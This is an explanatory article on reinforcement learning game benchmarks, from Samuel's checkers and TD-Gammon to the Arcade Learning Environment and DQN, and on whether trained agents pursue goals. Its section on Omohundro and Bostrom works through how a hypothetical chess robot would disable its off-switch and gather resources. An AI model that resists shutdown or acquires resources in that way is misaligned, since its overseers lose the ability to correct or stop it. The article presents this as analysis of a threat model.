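# Game benchmarks in reinforcement learning and the idea of AI as a goal-maximising agent

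## Background: agents, rewards and two meanings of "maximising"

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training changes it so that its later actions bring in more reward. Games suit this method because most of them already keep score. RL researchers have therefore relied heavily on games as benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing methods under the same rules. They have relied most on games for the Atari 2600, a home video game console.

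The statement that a program trained this way "maximises its score" can be about the training or about the trained program. It is close to a definition of the training, but a much stronger claim about the program. The stronger claim is relevant to an old expectation that advanced AI systems will be goal-maximising agents, which represent a goal and choose the actions they expect to achieve it best. Whether success at Atari supports that expectation at all depends on which meaning is intended.

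### Agent, environment, reward

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles face each other across the screen and knock a ball back and forth. The learning program, called the agent in RL, controls the right-hand paddle. The environment is everything the agent acts on, including the opponent, which the game's own code controls. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page documents the version most researchers use. In that version, the agent observes a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels and has six actions, which amount to moving the paddle up, moving it down or keeping it still. The agent wins a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when the ball gets past its own paddle. The reward is the change in score, so it is +1 or −1 at those moments and 0 the rest of the time.

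The agent receives an image and picks an action. The game then advances four frames and returns a new image and a reward. This repeats until one side has 21 points, which ends the episode. To add some randomness, the software continues the previous action instead of the new one a quarter of the time.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. A policy could be a short, hand-written list of conditions, but in Atari research it is usually a neural network that takes in pixels and outputs either a probability or an estimated value for each action. Researchers usually give the network the last four images together because one is rarely enough. A still picture of Pong, for example, does not show which way the ball is travelling. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that Atari screens are therefore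 only partial observations of the game, not its full state.

### Return, discounting and value

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. Most RL algorithms count later rewards for less: they multiply each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Because chance enters into both the game and the policy, the quantity that training tries to raise is an average, the expected discounted return:

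V_π(s) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here s is the present situation, π is the policy, r₀ is the reward for the action taken now, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards one step later, two steps later and so on. E_π is the average over all the ways the game might go if the agent follows π. The value function, V_π, gives each situation a number for how well the agent does on average from there if it follows π. In Pong, a situation where the ball is about to slip past the opponent has a value near +1, counting only the current rally. An action value does the same for a situation and a move together. Q-learning, the method behind the best-known Atari agent, estimates action values and picks the move with the highest one.

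With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ now, or about 0.37. A hundred steps of Atari last roughly seven seconds, at four frames a step and sixty frames a second, so the discount is quite steep by human standards. Discounting is also mathematically convenient, because a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 instead of infinity.

The choice of γ can change which policy counts as best. Suppose one policy wins a single point after 50 steps and another wins two points, after 150 and 200 steps. With γ at 0.99 the first is worth about 0.61 and the second about 0.36, so the quick single point is better. With γ at 0.999 the figures are about 0.95 and 1.68, and the order flips. "Optimal" in RL therefore always means optimal for a given reward and a given discount. (Whether every goal can take this form at all, as the so-called reward hypothesis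 has it, is a separate matter.)

### Exploration and rare rewards

Nobody tells the agent which actions are good, so it has to try them, and it learns only about those it tries. It must keep choosing between exploring, which means trying actions whose results are still uncertain, and repeating the actions that have worked best so far. An agent that never explores can get stuck permanently. For example, the Farama Foundation documents that several Atari games, including Breakout, stay frozen until the player presses a button. Until then the picture does not change, no reward arrives and the episode never ends, so an agent that never pressed the fire button in Breakout would have nothing to learn from.

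Learning can get started in Pong because a player who moves at random loses most rallies but wins a few by luck. It gets much harder when rewards are sparse. If the first reward in a game required one particular sequence of ten actions, with six possible actions at each step, a random player would find it about once in sixty million attempts. Until then, every policy tried would score the same, so the scores would give no indication of how to improve the policy.

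Delayed rewards cause a related problem, because the agent must work out which of its earlier actions earned them. In Pong, the agent hits the winning shot well before it scores the point, and its moves in between make no difference. The problem is worse in Skiing, where the player loses a little reward at every step as time passes and gets the large reward for steering between the flags only at the end of the run. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that standard deep networks did worse than random play at Skiing. Their own agents reached human scores, but only after the researchers added extra rewards for speed and for getting closer to the flags.

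### What a benchmark is for

A benchmark fixes the tasks, the amount of practice and the way of scoring. Without one, each research group would choose its own test problems, and their results would not be comparable. Even small choices matter. In Atari games that give the player several lives, an agent's results can change a great deal depending on whether losing one life ends the episode. Castro notes that two popular software libraries end it by default and two others do not. A shared benchmark settles such choices in advance, provided people follow it. It also lets researchers sum up results in one figure. For Atari this is usually the human-normalised score, which puts games with very different points on a common scale.

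An agent's benchmark score can differ from the quantity it is trained to maximise. Atari agents train on discounted return, but papers report the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode. Castro observes that these are different objectives. Discounting can favour one quick point over two slow ones, even though the two slow points give a higher score.

A superhuman Pong player has little practical use. Researchers hope that a method that does well on the standard games will also do well on problems that matter, but game scores alone cannot show whether that success will transfer.

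### Two claims about maximising

A benchmark ranks policies by how much reward they collect. Two claims about such policies are easy to run together:

- **Selection:** the training process selects policies with high return.
- **Pursuit:** the trained policy itself represents a goal, and plans so as to achieve it.

Selection concerns how a policy came about. In one common kind of training, the agent plays a batch of games, and the algorithm then makes actions that led to won points slightly more probable and actions that led to lost points slightly less probable. The algorithm uses the reward to compute these updates, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The network's inputs are images and usually do not include the reward. The score may be visible on the screen, but a policy need not use it. Disconnecting the reward after training would not change how the paddle moves.

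Pursuit concerns how the policy works, and it does not follow from selection, as Pong shows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the computer opponent's paddle moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. The height of the opponent's paddle therefore tracks the height of the ball with a slight delay. An agent's policy could be to move its own paddle up if the opponent's is higher, down if it is lower, and otherwise keep it still.

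This policy uses no information about the ball, has no representation of points and predicts nothing. Its paddle will still usually be about where the ball arrives, and a few more conditions on where along the paddle to meet the ball could turn some of its hits into winning shots. Training would favour this policy over almost any policy it started from. It would not favour a planner over a reflex that makes the same moves in every situation they meet. The two have exactly the same expected return, because that return depends on a policy only through the actions it produces.

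Real agents have learned something very close to this reflex. Delfosse and colleagues built agents that make decisions through human-readable steps, ending in a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests. The Pong tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were more than 99% correlated. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both their agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes the same reliance on the opponent in a network with only two layers of 16 units, which received the positions of the paddles and ball as numbers.

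Maps of which parts of the screen influence a network are a less reliable guide. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes an agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time and, by this measure, responded to little except its own paddle as the ball approached. Delfosse and colleagues made maps of their deep networks that highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested sensible play, and they found the shortcut only by hiding the opponent.

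The collapse does not by itself show that the deep networks had no goal. A player who was desperate to win, but who had learned to find the ball by watching the other paddle, would collapse too. The decision tree is better evidence because we can read all of it. It tests some distances and outputs a move, and it contains no stored objective and no search.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the distinction in general form, separating what a system "is *optimized* to do" from what it "*optimizes* for", if anything. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap does not meet this definition. Its designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the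 cap itself does no searching. On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure and cannot be established from its behaviour alone.

Agents that use Q-learning are hard to classify. They pick the action with the highest estimated return, which resembles pursuing a goal. But they maximise only over a handful of estimates for the current move, and a network can produce those estimates without looking ahead. Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN, a variant that searches through possible futures to compute its estimates, as their example of an optimiser. Plain Q-learning has no such search built in, though they allow that a large enough network might learn one.

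Networks can learn to look ahead without being designed to. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no explicit model of the game. Under the paper's definition, a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity predicted where it would next push each box far better than the same classifiers trained on the board alone. The decoded plans changed as the network computed. In one level, a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could also steer the agent by altering its internal plans.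 *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) also found an internal plan that helped cause the network's actions and predicted them about 50 steps ahead.

Training on reward produced something like a reflex in one game and planning in another. The task probably explains much of this difference, since Sokoban requires foresight and Pong does not, but the networks differed too, and the Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues ran three rounds of computation before every move. Whether a trained system pursues a goal has to be tested for each system separately, and there is no agreed way to do this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) acknowledges this lack of agreement and argues for examining internal representations alongside behaviour. Researchers are still discussing what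 a goal representation consists of, as in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026).

A policy that pursues a goal need not pursue reward. In Pong, it might aim to get the ball past the opponent, which always coincides with reward, without aiming at the reward itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. It argues that selecting for high reward does not by itself produce such an agent. The argument covers only methods that adjust the policy directly and use no model of the environment.

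## Games and reward before Atari (1950s to 2012)

In the 1950s, researchers wrote programs that learned to play board games as a way of testing learning methods. By 2012, several theorists had described advanced AI as a maximiser of reward or utility, mostly while trying to define intelligence. Both lines of work developed without Atari games, and for decades they had little to do with each other.

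### Samuel's checkers program

In 1959 Arthur Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could become better at checkers than its programmer after eight to ten hours of play. Samuel, who worked at IBM, chose a game because it leaves out many of the complications of real life. Checkers has a definite goal and known rules, and he noted that many economically important problems lack such rules.

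The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. It then chose its move by assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. It learned by changing the weights. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead from the position that followed. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so Alpha increased the weights of features that had counted in the position's favour. When Alpha won, Beta received its weights. The program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, usually after three losses, so that Alpha would not stay stuck with poor weights.

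Samuel set one weight by hand, the value of having more pieces than the opponent, and did not let the program change it. He called it one of the instructions "defining its task". If its sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and learning would make it better at that game. The program was an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it searched through possible moves for those that scored well on an explicit formula. But Samuel had written the search and fixed the main part of the goal himself.

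Samuel also had to give the program what he called a sense of direction. A player with two kings against one can win after almost any move, so a program that only distinguishes winning positions from others may keep moving without ever finishing the game. He therefore shrank each score slightly for every move of delay, which has much the same effect as a discount factor.

The version that adjusted its own weights reached a fair amateur standard, and Samuel recorded that good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable". Its reputation soon far exceeded its ability. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, quoting a history by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, describes the program's win in a publicised 1962 game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the best players in the United States. Nealey had not yet won his state championship, and the game was level until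 he made an elementary blunder. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world title. Many people still believed that computers had solved checkers, and in 1992 an official at a Canadian funding agency gave that as a reason for refusing Schaeffer a grant.

### TD-Gammon

Learning from play produced a much stronger result in backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated the chances of each outcome from a board position. The program scored the position that each legal move would lead to and chose the move with the best expected result. It played both sides and started from random weights, so its first games were aimless and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play.

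The network learned by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction towards the one that follows it. After each move the weights changed by

Δw = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1…t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k

Here w stands for the network's weights, Y_t for its estimate at move t, and α for a small number that sets the size of the correction. The gradient ∇_w Y_k is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for position k fastest. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the correction reaches back to earlier positions. If the estimated chance of a White win rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a move, the update raises the estimates for the positions that led there. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}, which is the only time reward enters. In 1992 Tesauro counted Samuel's program among the early examples of the method.

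In the first experiments, the network received only the number of pieces at each point on the board. After 200,000 games against itself, the best such network played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on recorded expert games and given hand-made features. TD-Gammon proper used those features too, so it is only partly true that it learned from self-play alone.

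With the features added, TD-Gammon came close to the best humans. The first version lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, about a quarter of a point per game. The second lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. A later one lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. These are small samples for a dice game, but experts who studied individual moves were also impressed. For about thirty years they had played certain opening rolls by moving one piece to an exposed point. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and tournament players switched to it.

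Backgammon suits this method unusually well. Tesauro explained that the dice lead the learner into varied positions, and that even games played at random eventually end, so the learner always gets a result. In chess or Go, a program that played only itself might see a narrow range of positions and settle on a poor strategy that happened to work against itself. Tesauro also warned that outside games, a learner often lacks a fast, exact simulation for practice.

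### The complaint about specialists

Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon, which played backgammon, could each play only one game. Legg and Hutter (2007) saw the same limitation in IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. They wrote in *Universal Intelligence* that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

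Michael Genesereth and colleagues at Stanford University launched the General Game Playing competition in 2005 in response to the specialisation of programs in single games. Entrants did not know in advance which games their programs would face. Shortly before each match, the organisers sent the programs the rules in a formal logical language, and the programs then had to play without human help. Programmers could not build in openings or features for a particular game, so the contest rewarded general methods of search and of judging positions.

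The programs still had a great advantage over a newcomer to an arcade, who has to work out from the screen what the objects are, what the controls do and what earns points. The programs had complete and exact rules, which they could use to simulate any line of play.

### Intelligence as the pursuit of goals

By then it was standard teaching that an AI system is an agent with something to maximise. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* presents the field as the design of rational agents. A rational agent takes the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given what it has observed and the knowledge its designer built in. The measure is the designer's standard of success, and the agent need not represent it. In one of the book's examples, a cleaning robot that sucks when the floor beneath it is dirty and otherwise moves to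 the next square can count as rational. The definition therefore covers simple reflex agents as well as planners.

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, made a more specific claim, the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. The hypothesis is about how to express a goal, not what a trained system pursues. For example, if the goal is to get out of a maze quickly, the agent can receive −1 for each step until it is out, so the shortest route earns the highest total. It is harder to say whether every goal can be expressed this way, and later theorems state the conditions under which one can.

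Legg and Hutter put reward at the centre of a definition of intelligence. They collected about 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Not every definition mentioned goals; one psychologist had called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter accepted that an agent might be intelligent without having an objective, but argued that nobody could then observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence.

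They then needed a way to tell an arbitrary machine what its goal was. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and they could not assume that the machine understood language. They settled on the method people use with animals, which is to reward the right behaviour. The agent's goal is then always to maximise reward, and the environment determines what earns it. This step turned "achieving goals" into "collecting reward", and it allowed them to write the definition as a formula:

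Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^{−K(μ)} V_μ^π

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing actions from the history so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V_μ^π is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
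- 2^{−K(μ)} is the environment's weight in the sum, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The cap on total reward replaces the discount factor, γ. With any fixed γ, an agent effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead than that.

To see how the weights work, suppose there are only two environments. One rewards the agent for pressing two buttons alternately and has a complexity of 3 bits, while the other is chess, at 10 bits. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/1024. A chess machine that wins every game but never adapts to the buttons might earn 0 and 1, for a score of 0 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/1024, or about 0.001. A simple learner that soon discovers the alternation but can't play chess well might earn 0.8 and 0, for a score of 0.1. By this measure, the simple learner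 is about a hundred times more intelligent. Legg and Hutter accepted this kind of result and ranked Deep Blue below a very basic learning program.

The argument for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers equally well and gives 58. Legg and Hutter considered this preference part of intelligence and wanted the measure to reward it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. Another difficulty is that the length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011)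 acknowledges that no language is the canonical choice and that the choice can change the results considerably. K is also impossible to compute in general.

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It uses these programs to predict the total reward that would follow each possible action over a fixed number of future steps, assuming that it also chooses its later actions optimally. It then takes the action with the highest expected total. No computer could run this procedure exactly, so AIXI serves as a standard of perfect play.

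AIXI is a goal-maximising agent in the full sense, because it models the world, represents reward as its objective and searches for the best plan. Υ, the measure on which AIXI scores highest, requires none of these features because it depends only on the rewards an agent collects. Legg and Hutter wrote that they did not care whether an agent looked intelligent on the inside.

### Why almost any goal might lead to the same behaviour

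Other theorists asked what a powerful maximiser would do. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) begins with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that without careful design such a robot would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do so even though nobody had programmed it to.

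The reasoning is expected-value arithmetic. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off for good before the first of them. If it does nothing, it can expect 900 wins. If it can disable the switch by giving up 20 wins, it can expect 980, so it would prefer to do so even without any fear of death. More computing power would also help it find better moves, so it has a reason to obtain some. The same reasons apply if the goal is proving theorems or making money, because few goals are easier for a machine to achieve when it is switched off or short of resources.

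Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he defended two theses. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so we cannot count on a very capable system to have goals we would approve of. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including surviving, keeping their final goals unchanged, and gaining better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Omohundro and Bostrom both described these as tendencies. Omohundro allowed that designers could counteract them, and Bostrom described cases in which an agent would serve its goal best by changing it.

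The argument about Omohundro's robot applies only to a system that can predict what would happen if somebody switched it off, has goals that depend on results far enough ahead, and has some means of interfering. TD-Gammon chooses the move with the best expected result, but however often it wins, its only options are legal backgammon moves and its estimates concern only the current game.

Omohundro argued that a system able to improve itself would come to act like a maximiser of expected utility. He reasoned that a system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources by its own standards, so it would make its preferences consistent if it could. He based this argument on economic theory, not on evidence from programs that had learned to play games, and it concerned systems that did not yet exist.

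### Where the two lines met

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) applied the theory to games with a practical version of AIXI. They replaced the two impossible parts of the definition with ones a computer could run. Their agent considered a limited family of models, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, instead of all programs. It also sampled some possible futures at random and concentrated on the promising ones, instead of examining them all. The co-authors included Hutter and David Silver, who later led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo.

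They tested the agent on nine small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, and a poker game with three cards. Given enough experience and search, it came close to the best possible play on the eight smaller ones, but it learned slowly. Noughts and crosses took half a million steps of experience against an opponent that moved at random.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could not see the maze. At each step it received 16 bits describing adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It gained 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues counted this as a gap in its play, though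 they list no reward for catching a ghost, so chasing could have raised its score only indirectly. They also wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

Two years later Joel Veness, by then at the University of Alberta, and Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, worked on a usable form of the intelligence measure. They generated random programs in a very simple programming language, used each one as an environment and averaged an agent's rewards over the sample. Short programs are more common in such a sample, so simpler environments count for more without separate weighting. They ran each program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

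Veness also co-wrote, with three others, the paper that introduced the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software that made Atari games into a standard test. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, open with the long-standing aim of creating algorithms that are competent at many tasks without special tailoring. They cite Russell, Hutter and Legg for theories of this "big" AI, and name the General Game Playing competition as a sign of interest in the same aim. Their call for tests on many varied games resembles Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments", limited to a set that a computer can run.

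These links show that some of the same people and ambitions were behind both the theory and the benchmark, but not that the later Atari agents descended from AIXI. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) attributes the best-known advances in game playing, from TD-Gammon to Atari, to experiment and engineering, with many theoretical questions still open.

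## The Arcade Learning Environment and the deep Q-network (2012 to 2015)

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software from the University of Alberta. Yavar Naddaf, one of its four creators, wrote his 2010 master's thesis there on playing Atari 2600 games without game-specific programming. By 2015 DeepMind had used ALE to train the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play dozens of the games from the pixels and the score.

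### From console to learning problem

The Atari 2600 dates from 1977, and developers wrote more than 500 games for it. A game cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes of code, and the console's 128 bytes of working memory store everything that changes during play, such as positions and timers. ALE runs the games on Stella, an open-source emulator that imitates the console's hardware. Stella can produce up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's speed.

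Each frame is 160 by 210 pixels, with up to 128 colours. The agent responds with one of 18 actions, each combining one of nine joystick positions with pressing the button or not.

ALE also has to supply the reward, usually the change in score, and detect the end of the game, using code that differs from game to game. Researchers can set a maximum episode length, because in Tennis an agent could otherwise make the game last forever by never serving.

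Using the game score as the reward sets the agent's goal by convention. Bellemare and colleagues noted that people often play without trying to maximise their score, and gave this as one reason to be cautious when comparing agents with humans.

### Why commercial games

Bellemare and colleagues argued that a fair test of general competence needs tasks that are varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice, and free of experimenter's bias because somebody else made them. Researchers who write their own test problems may unintentionally suit them to their own methods. Atari games include shooters, puzzles, sports and adventures, and their designers, who knew nothing about RL, wanted to challenge human players.

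Unlike ALE's games, most of the problems in the Reinforcement Learning Competition came from researchers themselves, who usually gave the agents facts such as the positions of objects. An Atari agent has to extract such facts from the screen. Bellemare and colleagues also compared ALE with formal measures of intelligence, including Legg and Veness's. They considered those measures conceptually clean but still far less practical than a large set of existing games.

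### Five games for tuning, fifty for testing

Machine-learning researchers normally test a system on data it was not trained on. Bellemare and colleagues applied this idea to whole games. They adjusted their methods on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and ran them on fifty others. To choose the fifty, they started from the 381 Atari games listed on Wikipedia, kept the 123 that met conditions such as having a single-player mode and running in ALE, and drew from those at random.

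The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate and the description of the screen without using the test games, and could not change them later to suit a particular game. The agents still practised on the test games. An agent started each game knowing nothing, played 5,000 episodes to learn it, and then played 500 more for its score.

Their agents used SARSA(λ), a close relative of Q-learning, and estimated action values as weighted sums of features, much as Samuel's checkers program scored positions. The researchers tried five sets of features. One divided the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. Another, designed to detect moving objects, did reasonably well on the five tuning games and far worse on the rest, a kind of failure the protocol is meant to expose.

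In 40 of the 55 games, learning agents beat all the simple baselines, which were random play, repeating a single action, and repeating a single action with occasional random moves. Beating these baselines did not require good play. The best learner averaged 5.2 points in Breakout, against 3.0 for repeating a single action, and it lost at Pong by about 19 points. In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent that does not play loses no points.

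Bellemare and colleagues also tested two planning programs. ALE can save the state of a game and return to it, so these programs could try out sequences of actions in the emulator before choosing one. They were goal-maximising agents in a straightforward sense, with the score as the goal. In 49 of the 55 games, at least one of them beat every learner and baseline. The better one scored 364 in Breakout and won at Pong 21–0.

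The two planning programs had a perfect simulator and took about 15 seconds to choose each action, which covered a twelfth of a second of play. The better one looked at most 300 frames ahead, or five seconds. Both had the score as an explicit goal, but they scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge because the player must cross a room full of hazards before earning anything, and every reward was further ahead than they could search.

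### Q-learning and the trouble with neural networks

A learning agent without a simulator has to get its estimates from experience. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning for this purpose in 1989. It estimates Q*(s, a), the highest expected return that any policy could achieve after taking action a in situation s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′) ]

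Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The value of a move is its reward plus the discounted value of the best move after it. An agent can start with arbitrary estimates and repeatedly adjust the left side of the equation towards the right side. In a small problem it can keep the estimates in a table, and they converge on the true values.

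Atari's 128 bytes of memory can take about 10³⁰⁸ different states, too many to list in a table of values. A neural network can estimate values for screens it was not trained on, but by 2013 many researchers distrusted combining neural networks with reinforcement learning. TD-Gammon had succeeded at backgammon, but attempts to repeat that success in chess, Go and checkers had gone less well, and many people concluded that backgammon was a special case. Researchers had also shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates never settle. Most of the field estimated values with weighted sums of features instead.

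Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues went back to neural networks in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) because deep networks, which have several layers, had recently brought large advances in computer vision and speech recognition. Their *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), published in *Nature*, presented a larger and more stable version and reported results on 49 games.

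### How DQN works

DQN converts each frame to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. It receives and acts on only every fourth frame, and its input is the last four frames it received. Skipping frames made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible to the agent because of the rate at which they blink, so the 2013 version used every third frame for that game. The 2015 version merged each frame with the one before it and needed no exception.

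The stacked frames enter a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, so a detector that responds to a ball works wherever the ball is. The 2015 network has three convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 512 units and one output for each available action, with about 1.7 million adjustable weights in all. Each output estimates the value of one action, so the agent can choose after a single pass through the network.

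**Target and loss.** Training reduces the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. For weights θ, the loss is

L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

The first part, r + γ max Q, is the target, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights. Suppose that in Pong the network estimates the value of moving up at 0.70. The agent moves up and gets no reward, and the highest estimate for the next screen is 0.80. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, so training raises the 0.70 estimate slightly. When an episode ends, there is no next move, so the target is just r. Over many updates, the effect of a reward spreads back to the estimates for earlier screens.

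Because the target uses the highest of several estimates, it is likely to be too high when those estimates contain errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found overestimates in all 49 games and introduced a correction that later agents adopted.

DQN uses a method called experience replay. It stores the situation, action, reward and next situation from each of the latest million steps, and trains on batches of 32 steps drawn at random. Successive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order would be repetitive. It could also skew learning. If the network mostly chooses to move left, nearly all its new experience comes from the left of the screen, which can skew the next round of training. Random draws from a long memory reduce both problems. DQN trains on one batch for every four steps, so it also uses each stored step about eight times on average.

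The 2015 version of DQN added a **target network**, a frozen copy of the network with older weights θ⁻. DQN computes its targets with this copy and replaces it every 10,000 steps. Neighbouring screens look alike, so raising the estimate for one often raises the estimate for the next. If the network being trained also computed the targets, this would raise the target and lead to another increase, and the estimates could keep growing.

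**Exploration.** At first the agent chooses every action at random. Over the first million frames the share of random actions falls to 10%, where it stays for the rest of training. Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. In tests, 5% of actions are random.

Some games award single points and others thousands, so one learning rate would not suit both. Mnih and colleagues therefore used reward clipping in training, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, because the agent can no longer tell large rewards from small ones. For example, if one target is worth 10 points and another 1,000, and both are equally easy to hit, the agent has no reason to prefer the second.

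In games with several lives, training also treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode. The discount already made DQN's training objective differ from the full game score that the papers report. Clipping and the rule about lives increased that difference, so DQN was, strictly speaking, trained to score often and soon.

### Seven games in 2013

The first DQN trained for 10 million frames on each of seven games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. It outscored earlier RL methods on all seven, sometimes by a wide margin. In Breakout it averaged 168 points, compared with 6 for the best earlier RL method. The usual summary is that DQN beat previous methods on six games, because that count also includes an evolutionary method, which searched for a network that could find one high-scoring sequence of play. That method's best game of Space Invaders scored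 higher than DQN's best.

The human in the comparison was an expert player who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN scored higher in Breakout (168 against 31), Enduro (470 against 368) and Pong (20 against −3). The expert's negative score in Pong means that they typically lost to the computer opponent, so the human standard was weaker than the word "expert" suggests. In Space Invaders DQN scored 581 against the human's 3,690, and it trailed by even more in Q*bert and Seaquest. Mnih and colleagues attributed these gaps to the need for long-term strategies.

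### Forty-nine games in 2015

For the *Nature* paper, DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play. The human player, this time a professional games tester, again had about two hours of practice per game. The tester used the same emulator without sound, could not pause or reload, and played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The agent played 30 episodes under the same time limit, each with a slightly different start.

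Mnih and colleagues calculated the human-normalised score as follows:

score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

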